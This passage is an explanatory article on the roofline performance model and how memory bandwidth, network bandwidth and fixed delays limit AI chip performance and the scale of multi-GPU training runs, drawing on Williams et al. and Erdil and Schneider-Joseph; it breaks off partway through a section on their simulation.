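# The roofline model and data-movement limits on AI scaling

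## The roofline model: two limits on computing speed

The roofline model estimates the highest speed at which a program can run on a particular computer. That speed is limited by how fast the processor does arithmetic and how fast memory supplies the numbers, and the lower limit applies. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson proposed the model in *Roofline* (2009) for the multicore processors of the time, which put several processing units ("cores") on one chip and differed a good deal from maker to maker. Engineers now use it for the chips that train AI models. Researchers have also extended the reasoning from one chip to a network of chips, to estimate how large a training run can become before moving data takes longer than computing.

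The roofline model began as a way to judge a chip before it was available. In 2005, IBM's forthcoming Cell processor was attracting a lot of interest, but Williams, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had neither the hardware nor a simulator. He worked out on paper how the chip's bottlenecks would limit its performance, then looked for a way to draw the result. His adviser, Patterson, named the model "Roofline", according to *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* (Kincade, 2017).

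### The basic terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A processor's arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and one GFLOP/s is a billion FLOP/s. Much numerical work consists of multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Each step counts as two FLOP.

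The numbers are mostly stored in main memory, on DRAM chips outside the processor. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second can travel between the two, and latency is how long a single request takes to come back. Intel's *Memory Performance in a Nutshell* illustrates the difference with a ship that carries a million DVDs across the ocean every day. Each disc may take six days to arrive, yet the bandwidth is tens of gigabytes per second. To avoid the trip to main memory, processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. According to Intel, the smallest cache in a large 2016 processor held 32 kilobytes and had a delay of one nanosecond.

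Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer holds a grid of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software turns each token into a list of numbers. A layer multiplies that list by its grid of parameters. Since the software handles many tokens together, the lists form a grid too, and the layer multiplies one matrix by another. After a batch of tokens has passed through all the layers, the training program measures the error in the network's predictions, works back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to it (more matrix multiplication), and adjusts every parameter once. This adjustment is called an update, and training repeats the cycle for each batch. Layers also do other things, such as rescaling their outputs, but those take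 only a few operations per number, while the matrix multiplication takes one multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) per parameter for each token. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* names multiply-add as the most frequent operation in modern neural networks.

### The formula and its graph

Suppose a program performs a certain number of FLOP and moves a certain number of bytes to and from main memory. The arithmetic takes at least the FLOP divided by the processor's peak rate. The data movement takes at least the bytes divided by the bandwidth. If the two go on at the same time, the program can finish no sooner than the slower of them. Dividing the program's FLOP by that time gives the formula of the 2009 paper:

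attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operational intensity)

Operational intensity is the number of operations the program performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. The formula assumes that the program computes and moves data at the same time. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, that with no overlap, the computing time and the data-movement time add up. The program then takes at most twice as long as the formula's minimum.

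The roofline model plots attainable speed on the vertical axis against operational intensity on the horizontal axis, both on logarithmic scales. The arithmetic limit is a flat line. The memory limit is a line rising at 45 degrees, because doubling the intensity doubles the speed that a given bandwidth can support. Together they look like a roof with one sloping side, and a program's speed must lie on or below the roof at its intensity. A program is memory-bound under the slope and compute-bound under the flat part. The two lines meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. A program with a lower intensity cannot reach the chip's full arithmetic speed, however well it is written.

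Williams and colleagues count only the bytes that pass between the caches and main memory. Data already in cache adds nothing to the count, so making better use of the cache raises a program's intensity. For example, one of their test programs is a stencil, which recomputes each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. It does 8 FLOP and moves 24 bytes per point, an intensity of 0.33 FLOP per byte. Eight of those bytes are old values that the processor loads into cache only to overwrite. An instruction that writes straight to memory avoids loading them, which raises the intensity to 0.5 without changing the arithmetic.

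Williams and colleagues chose the new term "operational intensity" because they thought the older terms, "arithmetic intensity" and "machine balance", measured traffic between processor and cache. That description only partly fits the earlier work. Mark Harris of NVIDIA, whose 2005 chapter they cite for "arithmetic intensity", defined it as operations per word transferred, and at least one of his examples involved transfers from main memory. Machine balance was originally the peak arithmetic rate divided by the peak rate of memory operations. But in the mid-1990s, McCalpin's *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance* replaced the peak memory rate with the sustained rate for data outside the cache. His balance is the ridge point measured per memory operation instead of per byte. The 2009 paper added the program's side of the comparison, drawn on the same graph. Writers on AI mostly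 use "arithmetic intensity" to mean operational intensity.

The paper's first example is a computer with two AMD Opteron X2 chips, a peak of 17.6 GFLOP/s and a measured memory bandwidth of 15 GB/s. A program with an intensity of 0.5 can run at no more than 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 GFLOP/s, less than half the peak. At an intensity of 2, memory could support 30 GFLOP/s, but the processors can reach only 17.6. The ridge point is 17.6 / 15, or about 1.2 (the paper gives it as 1.0).

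The successor chip, the Opteron X4, had twice as many cores and each core did twice as much arithmetic per clock cycle, so the peak rose slightly more than fourfold, to about 74 GFLOP/s. It fitted the same socket, though, and so had the same memory channels. With 15 GB/s for both machines, the formula gives these limits:

| Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Opteron X2 (GFLOP/s) | Opteron X4 (GFLOP/s) | Gain |
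|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |
| 2 | 17.6 | 30 | 1.7× |
| 8 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.2× |

The ridge point moves right, to 4.4 in the paper. That figure fits the 16.6 GB/s that Williams and colleagues measured on the X4, whose hardware was better at fetching data in advance; 15 GB/s would give 4.9. A program at intensity 0.5 would run only about a tenth faster, because it gains from the extra bandwidth but not from the fourfold increase in arithmetic speed.

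### Ceilings below the roof

Most programs run well below the roof. To help programmers decide what to fix first, the paper adds lines under the roof, called ceilings. Each ceiling marks the highest speed a program can reach without a particular optimisation.

The X2 reaches its full 17.6 GFLOP/s only with an even mix of additions and multiplications, because the chip has separate units for each. An uneven mix halves the limit to 8.8. A program that also fails to keep several operations going at once, or to use the instructions that process numbers in pairs, is limited to 2.2. Memory bandwidth drops from 15 GB/s to 11 without software prefetching, which means requesting data before the program needs it. If the data also sits in the memory attached to the other chip, bandwidth drops to 4.8. The lowest limit, 2.7 GB/s, applies to a program whose only memory optimisation is to read its data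 in order.

The gap between two ceilings is the most a programmer can gain from the optimisation between them, and a program's intensity determines which gaps matter. At an intensity of 8, even 2.7 GB/s supports 21.6 GFLOP/s, more than the X2 can compute, so improving memory access would not help. At one-eighth, the best possible bandwidth supports only 1.9 GFLOP/s, which is below the lowest arithmetic ceiling, so only memory optimisations can help. Between roughly 0.15 and 6.5, both kinds can help. Williams and colleagues rank the ceilings by effort, with those a compiler can handle at the bottom, and they advise raising a program's intensity first.

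### Four machines and four programs

To test the model, Williams and colleagues took four dual-chip computers and four kernels, small programs that do the core work of larger scientific codes. One kernel multiplies a vector by a sparse matrix, a matrix made up mostly of zeros. The second is the stencil. The third simulates a magnetised fluid on a grid, and the fourth is a three-dimensional fast Fourier transform (FFT), which breaks a signal into its frequencies. They tuned each kernel heavily for each machine. The speeds are in GFLOP/s:

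| Machine | Peak | Ridge point | Sparse matrix | Stencil | Magnetised fluid | 3-D FFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | 75 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| AMD Opteron X4 | 74 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ | 19 | 0.33 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| IBM Cell | 29 | 0.65 | 11.8 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 15.7 |

The intensities of the 16 combinations ranged from 0.25 to 1.64, with a median of 0.60. All were far below the ridge points of the Xeon and the X4, and neither machine exceeded a fifth of its peak on any kernel. The Cell was faster than both on every kernel, although its peak was well under half of theirs.

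All 16 results stayed under the predicted upper limits. This alone is weak evidence for the model, because a limit built from the hardware's own best rates should hold for any program. Some results also came very close to their limits, which is stronger evidence. The sparse-matrix kernel drew 11.1 GB/s from the Xeon's memory against a limit of 11.2, and 47.1 GB/s on the Cell against a limit of 47.6. Williams and colleagues also report that each result lay above the next ceiling down. This is true except for the FFT on the T2+, which reached 9.2 GFLOP/s against a lower ceiling of 9.3, a gap about the size of a rounding error.

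They also argue that a low ridge point makes a machine easier to program. The T2+ was the easiest of the four to program and the Xeon was among the hardest, which fits this claim. The Cell was awkward despite its low ridge point, because programmers had to move data into its local memories by hand. The T2+'s reported ridge point is also doubtful. The peak and bandwidth values printed in the paper put it between 0.5 and 0.7, so the Cell's may have been lower.

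### What a bound rules out

The roofline is an upper bound on a program's speed. On the Opteron X2, a program of intensity 0.5 cannot exceed 7.5 GFLOP/s, but it may run at less than 2. How close real programs come to the bound depends heavily on what they do. For matrix multiplication on ordinary processors, the bound is close to a prediction. *Waypoint* (2026) sets out a stricter model that adds at most 3% to the roofline's estimated running time, and at some matrix sizes the best software libraries come within 0.03% of the estimates.

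*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports errors above 95% when a plain roofline is used to predict running times on two recent processors, NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300A. Some of the error comes from using peak rates from the manufacturers' datasheets. The B200's datasheet lists 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, but the chip sustains only 1,100 to 1,400 trillion. By their estimate, such gaps make the predicted time too short by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem for bandwidth in 2009 by measuring the sustained rate instead of using the memory chips' nominal rate. A second cause is harder to fix. On the B200, data passes through several stages in turn before the arithmetic starts, and the roofline omits those delays because it takes only the larger of the computing time and the data-transfer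 time. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also attribute some of the error to using a single bandwidth figure, which ignores the MI300A's large cache and so makes the predicted time too long, rather than too short, for data already in the cache.

### Objections, and the one about latency

When Williams and colleagues presented the model, one objection was that it ignores caches. They replied that operational intensity already includes them, because it counts only the traffic the caches fail to absorb. A bigger cache would not necessarily help, because three of their four kernels already moved close to the minimum possible data, and doubling the cache would not have changed those kernels' intensities.

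If a program's data fits in a cache, the sloping line can show that cache's bandwidth instead of main memory's, with intensity counted per byte of cache traffic. The flat line can also show a limit on something other than floating-point arithmetic. One phase of the FFT only rearranges data, so its performance was plotted in exchanges per second. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) uses a version that counts instructions, because database queries on graphics processors (GPUs) rarely involve floating-point operations.

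Williams and colleagues gave a less complete reply to the objection that the model ignores latency, the long wait for main memory. They answered that the ceilings already reflect this wait, since the ceiling for programs without software prefetching is lower because such programs cannot hide it. A program hides the wait by having many requests under way at once, so that data keeps arriving while later requests are still travelling. According to Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the amount of data in flight must equal bandwidth times latency.

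*Optimizing AMD Opteron Memory Bandwidth, Part 1* (John McCalpin, University of Texas at Austin, 2010) works this out for an Opteron from the same family as the X4. Memory could deliver 12.8 GB/s with a latency of 74 nanoseconds, so 947 bytes had to be in flight to sustain that rate. Processors fetch memory in 64-byte blocks called cache lines, so this meant 14.8 lines. One core could have only 8 outstanding, which limited it to 6.9 GB/s. A simple program that added up a long list of numbers got 4.1 GB/s. It performed one addition per 8 bytes, an intensity of 0.125, and ran at about 0.5 GFLOP/s, while the roofline drawn from peak bandwidth would have allowed 1.6 GFLOP/s.

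The gap has widened since. A 56-core Intel Xeon from 2023 needs 513 cache lines in flight to use its full 307.2 GB/s, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Multicore Era* (2025). Each core can track 16 in its first-level cache. All 56 cores together can track more than enough, but a single core is limited to 9.57 GB/s, about 3% of the total, unless the hardware fetches further data in advance. The same calculation for a 2010 Xeon gives 9.55 GB/s. Programs that follow a chain of pointers get even less bandwidth. Each read supplies the address of the next one, so the processor cannot send its requests ahead of time, as Algorithmica's *Memory-Level Parallelism* explains. With one line in flight, a core of the 2023 Xeon would receive about 0.6 GB/s.

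So the reply holds for programs that keep enough memory requests in flight, as the four kernels did. For other programs, someone must first measure a lower ceiling, because the formula does not account for latency. In the appendix to their manuscript, Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) acknowledge that bandwidth falls when too few cores generate memory traffic, and suggest a separate ceiling for each such case.

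Arithmetic units also have delays, which GPUs hide by switching among thousands of threads, or separate streams of instructions. NVIDIA describes an extreme case in which a single thread reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations. Its intensity of 1,000 operations per byte puts it far to the right of the ridge point, under the flat roof, yet it leaves nearly the whole chip idle. *From 80x to 385x* (2026) gives a more realistic example, the tuning of a GPU search program. An early version used 45% of the main-memory bandwidth, 14% of the second-level cache's bandwidth and 21% of its busiest arithmetic unit. Latency limited it, keeping it "under every roof". The final version kept twice as many threads active and reached 77% of the cache's bandwidth, which then became the limit.

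## What limits a single AI chip

Language models mostly multiply matrices. Whether arithmetic or memory limits an AI chip running them therefore depends mainly on the operational intensity of matrix multiplication, which varies with the sizes of the matrices.

### The intensity of a matrix multiplication

Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns gives a result with M rows and N columns. Each entry in the result is a sum of K products, so the whole job takes M × N × K multiply-accumulates (MACs). The chip must also read both inputs from main memory and write the result back, which moves at least MK + KN + MN values. Dividing the values by the MACs gives:

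values moved per MAC = 1/M + 1/N + 1/K

The chip is in balance when this sum equals its memory bandwidth, in values per second, divided by its arithmetic rate, in MACs per second. If the sum is larger, the multiplication is memory-bound. The shortest side matters most because it contributes the largest fraction to the sum.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out the balance for NVIDIA's H100. At 8-bit precision, where each value takes one byte, the H100 can perform about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^15 MACs per second, and its memory delivers 3.35 TB/s. It therefore needs about 299 MACs per byte, or roughly 600 FLOP per byte. Multiplying two square matrices with side d moves 3/d bytes per MAC, so the sides must be about 900. The answer is the same at 16-bit precision, because the arithmetic rate and the number of values the memory delivers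 per second both halve.

When the sides of square matrices double, multiplying them takes eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much memory traffic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article to the paper, treats memory traffic as negligible once the matrices hold more than about 10 million values in total. Square matrices reach that total when their sides are about 1,800, and at that size the H100's arithmetic takes twice as long as its data movement.

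If two sides are 12,288 and the third is 16, the sum is almost exactly 1/16, so the chip performs just under 16 MACs per byte and reaches about 5% of its peak speed. Lengthening the other two sides would barely help, because the intensity can't exceed 16 however long they are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take 16 as the smallest practical side because the chip's matrix instructions typically need at least 8, and doubling that lets the chip load the next values while it works on the current ones. They allow a side this short only when the parameters stay in the chip's own memory, which avoids the main-memory traffic counted here.

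### Training and text generation

In a language model, the parameters fix two of the three sides of a matrix multiplication. The third is the number of tokens the chip processes together, which is usually in the thousands during training. For Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each chip multiplied matrices with sides of 12,288, 6,144 and 2,048, where 2,048 is the number of tokens. At 16-bit precision, this gives about 1,365 FLOP per byte, more than eight times the ridge point of the A100, the H100's predecessor. The backward pass requires two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. These have the same three sides in a different order, so their intensity is the same.

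A model first processes the whole prompt at once ("prefill"), then writes its answer one token at a time ("decode"). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound and decode as memory-bound. In prefill, a prompt of a little over 300 tokens is enough to balance an H100. In decode, the third side is 1, because the model needs each token before it can work out the next. The chip therefore fetches every parameter for a single MAC, which is 2 FLOP per byte at 8-bit precision and 1 at 16-bit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same range.

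An H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has to read all 70 GB for each token, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is 140 billion FLOP and takes about 0.07 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Some training also involves decode. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that generating answers took nearly 70% of the total time on average. Shorter answers finish first, so the batch shrinks, and a few long answers often determine how long the step takes. The claim that training is compute-bound therefore fits learning from existing text in large batches much better than it fits reinforcement learning.

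### Serving many users at once

A server can raise the intensity of decode by generating text for many users together. It reads each parameter once per step and applies it to every user's next token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for short conversations on one chip as the larger of two times:

- reading the parameters: bytes per parameter × parameters / bandwidth
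- arithmetic: 2 FLOP × parameters × users / peak FLOP/s

Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch of (bytes per parameter × peak FLOP/s) / (2 × bandwidth) users. For the H100 this is 299, the same number as before. Up to that point, adding users takes almost no extra time. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each of 299 users could still receive 48 tokens per second, for a total of about 14,000. Beyond that batch size, everyone's text arrives more slowly and the cost per token no longer falls.

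*PAPI* (2025) plots the roofline for OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on an A100. Its server uses speculation, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. With eight guesses per user, the multiplications by parameters were memory-bound at 16 users (128 tokens) and compute-bound above 32 users (256 tokens). Erdil's formula predicts that the shift from memory-bound to compute-bound occurs at 161 tokens.

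Many recent models need larger batches than this because they divide their layers into "experts" and send each token to only some of them. If each token goes to one of eight experts, each expert receives an eighth of the batch, so the server needs eight times as many tokens to reach the same intensity.

The stored context of each conversation sets a limit that is harder to overcome. To write a token, the model uses information from all the earlier tokens, a step called attention. For each earlier token, every layer stores two sets of numbers, known as keys and values, so the model does not have to recompute them. Each user needs a separate store, although all users share the model's parameters. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, attention therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size, and its memory traffic grows with the length of the conversation.

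*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this store. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and that each layer keeps eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At 8 bits per number, a token of context takes up about 164 kilobytes and an 8,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 GB. This has two consequences:

- **Capacity.** The H100 has 80 GB of memory and the parameters fill 70, leaving room for only seven such conversations.
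- **Traffic.** Even with unlimited capacity, each additional user would add 140 billion FLOP of arithmetic on the parameters and 1.3 GB of reading. However many users there were, the average intensity of that arithmetic would stay below 107 FLOP per byte, less than a fifth of what the H100 needs.

By the same calculation, conversations longer than about 1,400 tokens would keep the chip memory-bound on average at any number of users.

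### Arithmetic and memory on successive chips

The table compares NVIDIA's main AI chips since the A100. The A100 figures are those quoted in *PAPI*, and the rest come from NVIDIA's H100, GB200 and Vera Rubin specifications. NVIDIA's headline rates for the H100 and Blackwell assume "sparsity", meaning that half the values in one matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. The table uses the rates without sparsity, which are half as high. Arithmetic rates are in trillions of FLOP/s and ridge points are in FLOP per byte.

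| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit | Ridge point, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | n/a | 1.94 | 161 | n/a |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 313 | 625 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 |

The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format. The updated Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB300 matches the GB200's chip in bandwidth and in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic rates. Rubin, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, has less bandwidth than NVIDIA's preliminary figure of 22 TB/s. Amir (2026) reported the reduction in October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The arithmetic rates stayed the same, so the cut raised the 8-bit ridge point from 795 to 911.

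From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, more than 16-bit arithmetic speed (fourfold) but less than 8-bit (8.8-fold). 8-bit arithmetic ran twice as fast as 16-bit on earlier chips and runs more than four times as fast on Rubin. Rubin must therefore process about 456 tokens at a time to use its full 8-bit arithmetic capacity, compared with about 300 for the H100. It would still read the 70-billion-parameter model in 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 21 on the H100, so single-user generation gets much faster even though a larger share of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

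Ma and Patterson are more pessimistic, and expect the gap between arithmetic rate and bandwidth to keep growing. They report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. But 64-bit arithmetic is used mainly for scientific computing, and the table shows that the trend can reverse for a given format.

Their evidence on cost is more relevant to AI. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor. Part of the recent growth in bandwidth came from adding stacks, with five on the H100 and eight on Rubin. From 2023 to 2025, the price of HBM rose by about 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory became cheaper over a similar period. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling large chips with fast on-chip memory, but language models became too large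 for it and both companies had to add DRAM.

### Small multiplications and fixed delays

The roofline predicts that the time for a small square multiplication grows with the square of its side, because memory traffic dominates, and that the time for a large one grows with the cube. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed multiplications of different sizes on an A100, using NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS. They found a different pattern, with three regimes:

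1. **Constant.** The smallest multiplications all took about 4.5 microseconds. The main causes were fixed overheads, such as starting and finishing the GPU program.
2. **Linear.** At intermediate sizes, time rose in proportion to the side. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the likely reason is that the work was too small to occupy all of the chip's processing units.
3. **Cubic.** For large matrices, time rose with the cube of the side, as it should when arithmetic is the limit.

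The square-law regime is missing because the chip takes at least 4.5 microseconds whatever the matrix size, longer than the roofline time for any memory-bound square multiplication. At 16-bit precision, the A100's ridge point corresponds to square matrices with sides of about 480, for which the roofline time is only 0.7 microseconds. At a side of 128, the predicted time is 0.05 microseconds, about 90 times too short. The arithmetic alone does not take 4.5 microseconds until the sides reach about 890.

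Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full model of a chip corrects for this. It calculates the time for arithmetic and for data movement at each level of memory, from HBM through the caches to the arithmetic units, then adds the fixed delay to the longest of these times. It also uses measured clock speeds instead of the datasheet's, because chips slow down when they get hot. The 4.5 microseconds comes from one library on one chip, so better software might reduce it, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that other GPUs behave similarly.

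Fixed delays could also slow text generation. A model with 80 layers and four successive multiplications per layer performs 320 multiplications per token. At 4.5 microseconds each, the delays add up to 1.4 milliseconds. That is small next to the 21 milliseconds an H100 needs to read the 70-billion-parameter model, but it would be about 40% of the 3.6 milliseconds Rubin needs, if Rubin had the same delay per multiplication.

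Recent work compares the roofline with the measured speeds of real language models. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* divides the minimum time to read the parameters and context by the median time of 30 measured decode steps, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. As its title indicates, generation can be memory-bound without using the full bandwidth. Because the minimum is calculated from the datasheet bandwidth, the ratio doesn't separate fixed delays from any shortfall in the bandwidth the memory can achieve. *RooflineBench* (2026), a test for models on small devices, avoids this problem by measuring the achievable bandwidth first.

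Erdil added a term for the delay when several chips exchange results, then compared his predictions with commercial services. The fastest services on NVIDIA chips delivered about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B, both within about a factor of two of the predicted maximum. The match supports the single-chip formula only loosely, because the comparison also tests the assumed delay between chips.

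The fixed delay hardly matters for training yet. A single matrix multiplication in a large training run typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than the A100's minimum. But spreading the same work over more chips makes each chip's multiplications smaller, which lowers their arithmetic intensity and brings their running time closer to that minimum.

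## Splitting a training run across many chips

In a 2024 paper, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph examined how far developers can go on cutting the work into smaller pieces. They asked how large a training run can be, with present chips, networks and algorithms, if it has to finish in a fixed time without data movement seriously lowering utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful work. They also asked how far better hardware or algorithms could raise that size. An experiment would have taken millions of GPUs, so they used theory and a simulator.

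The analysis assumes that a training run lasts three months. According to Epoch AI, runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end. A run that needs more computation therefore requires more chips or faster ones.

### A simplified network

The paper models a simplified Transformer, the design behind most language models, as a stack of L blocks that each perform two matrix multiplications. The first lengthens each token's list of numbers from d_model to d_ff, and the second shortens it back to d_model. In a sparse model, each block has E experts, and each token goes to one of them. The model then has N = 2 × L × E × d_model × d_ff parameters. Training on one token takes 3 MACs for each parameter the token uses, including the backward pass.

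Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out attention because it usually takes much less arithmetic than the multiplications by parameters. They also assume that every expert receives the same number of tokens. Both choices make their limits optimistic.

### Four ways to divide the work

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. The copies arrive at different corrections for the parameters, so they must add these up before each update.
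- **Tensor parallelism** cuts the weight matrices into blocks and gives each chip one block. Each chip gets only part of each sum, so the chips must combine their results after nearly every multiplication.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip a few consecutive layers. A chip passes its results to the chip with the next layers.
- **Expert parallelism** puts different experts on different chips. A token's numbers travel whenever its next expert is somewhere else.

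Data and tensor parallelism both rely on the all-reduce, which adds up partial results from many chips and gives every chip the total. For each total, n chips must together receive at least 2(n − 1) values, or about two per chip. The table gives the traffic for the whole cluster per update, where b is the batch size in tokens and n is the number of parts the method divides the work into.

| Method | Values moved per update | Growth with n |
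|---|---|---|
| Data | 2N(n − 1) | proportional |
| Tensor | about 8bL√(d_ff × d_model × n), for large n | square root |
| Pipeline | 2b × d_model × (n − 1) | proportional |
| Expert | 2b × d_model × (L − 1)(n − 1)/n | levels off |

Tensor traffic grows only with the square root of n because developers can cut a matrix along both its length and its width. It is still the most frequent kind of traffic, and the heaviest at small n, so developers keep it on the fastest links available, such as NVLink, which connects NVIDIA's GPUs within a server or rack.

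These four methods are the only ways to split this network. A single multiplication can be split only along its tokens or its weights, and any other division assigns whole multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert.

Combining the methods keeps network traffic lowest because the number of GPUs is the product of the splits, while the total traffic is only the sum of what each method generates. The developers of Falcon-180B used 4,096 GPUs, split 64 ways by data, 8 by pipeline and 8 by tensor. With data parallelism alone, sending the corrections between 4,096 copies of the model instead of 64 would have taken about 65 times as much traffic. It would also have been impossible, because no single GPU could have held a copy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that for a dense model (one without separate experts) on a very large cluster, network traffic is lowest when the tensor split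 grows with the square root of the cluster size and the data and pipeline splits each grow with the fourth root. A cluster 16 times larger would have four times the tensor split and twice each of the others.

### Idle time in pipelines

If a whole batch went through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment and the chips would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share is

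(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, chips sit idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18%. The Falcon-180B estimate of 2,048 tokens per multiplication uses the same settings, with a batch of 4.2 million tokens divided among 64 copies of the model and each copy's share split into 32 microbatches.

Better schedules reduce the idle time. One gives each chip several separate groups of layers, so each microbatch passes through the pipeline more than once. This fills the pipeline sooner but requires more communication. Another, ZB-H2, postpones the part of the backward pass that no other stage is waiting for and runs it when the chip would otherwise be idle. This eliminates the idle time but needs roughly twice the memory and at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p stages. A 100-stage pipeline would therefore still split each model copy's share of the batch into about 200 microbatches.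 Each chip reads its weights again for every microbatch, so smaller microbatches increase memory traffic.

### Deriving the efficiency limit

The efficiency limit is the training run size beyond which chips spend too much time waiting for data. The derivation starts with the smallest piece of work that keeps one chip busy. Suppose a chip that performs C MACs per second multiplies a d′ × d′ block of weights by the numbers for b′ tokens, which takes d′²b′ MACs.

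1. **The network sets d′.** For each block of the model, the chip does six such multiplications, two forward and four backward. It also takes part in four all-reduces and receives about 8d′b′ values. Arithmetic grows with the square of d′ and traffic only in proportion to it, so a large enough block hides the traffic. The two times are equal when d′ = 4C / (3B_net), where B_net is the number of values per second the network delivers to the chip.
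2. **Memory sets b′.** After each microbatch, the chip adds new corrections for its d′² weights to a running total in main memory. It reads and writes d′² values for b′d′² MACs of arithmetic. The times match when b′ = C / B_mem, where B_mem is memory bandwidth in one direction, in values per second.
3. **Together they fix the largest efficient cluster.** The pipeline can have L stages and the experts E groups. The tensor split is d_ff × d_model / d′². With 2L microbatches, the data split is b / (2LEb′). Multiplying the four gives bN / (4LEd′²b′) chips.
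4. **A scaling rule ties the model to the run.** Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a given amount of training computation is best spent on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, now known as the Chinchilla rule. A run with 20N tokens takes 60N²/E MACs.

In a training time of t seconds, the cluster performs its number of chips × C × t MACs. Setting this equal to 60N²/E gives the largest N, and from it the largest efficient run T, in MACs:

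T = (1 / 960E) × (b/L × Ct / (d′²b′))²

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply this to a node of eight H100s, treated as one large chip because the links between nodes have the lowest bandwidth. At 16-bit precision, the node performs about 4×10^15 MACs per second. Its network delivers 2×10^11 values per second and its memory 6.7×10^12 in each direction. These figures give d′ of about 27,000 and b′ of about 600. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and three months (7.9 million seconds) of training, T for a dense model is about 10^28 MACs, or 2×10^28 FLOP. The run would train a model of about 13 trillion parameters on 2.5 million H100s.

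The limit grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch three times larger would raise it ninefold. The limit is less sensitive to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With k tokens per parameter, the 960 becomes 48k, so doubling k halves the limit.

### Why faster arithmetic lowers the limit

Both d′ and b′ grow with C. Substituting them into the formula shows that T is proportional to

B_net⁴ × B_mem² / C⁴

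Doubling the arithmetic rate while bandwidth stays the same cuts the limit to one-sixteenth. A faster chip finishes its piece sooner, so each piece must be bigger to leave time for the data to arrive, and the same model can be split into fewer pieces.

From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic became 3.2 times faster per node, while network bandwidth doubled and memory bandwidth rose 2.2-fold, so the limit fell from 3×10^28 FLOP to 2×10^28. Reaching the A100's limit would take about 10 million A100s. H100s would still finish sooner than A100s in a cluster of any given size, though they would be idle for more of the time.

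### The full simulation

The formula covers one bottleneck at a time. The simulator combines them, using the model of a single chip described earlier, the speeds and delays of each level of the network, and pipeline idle time. For a run of a given size, it tests every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that finishes in three months. The batch size and number of layers grow with the model being trained. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone.

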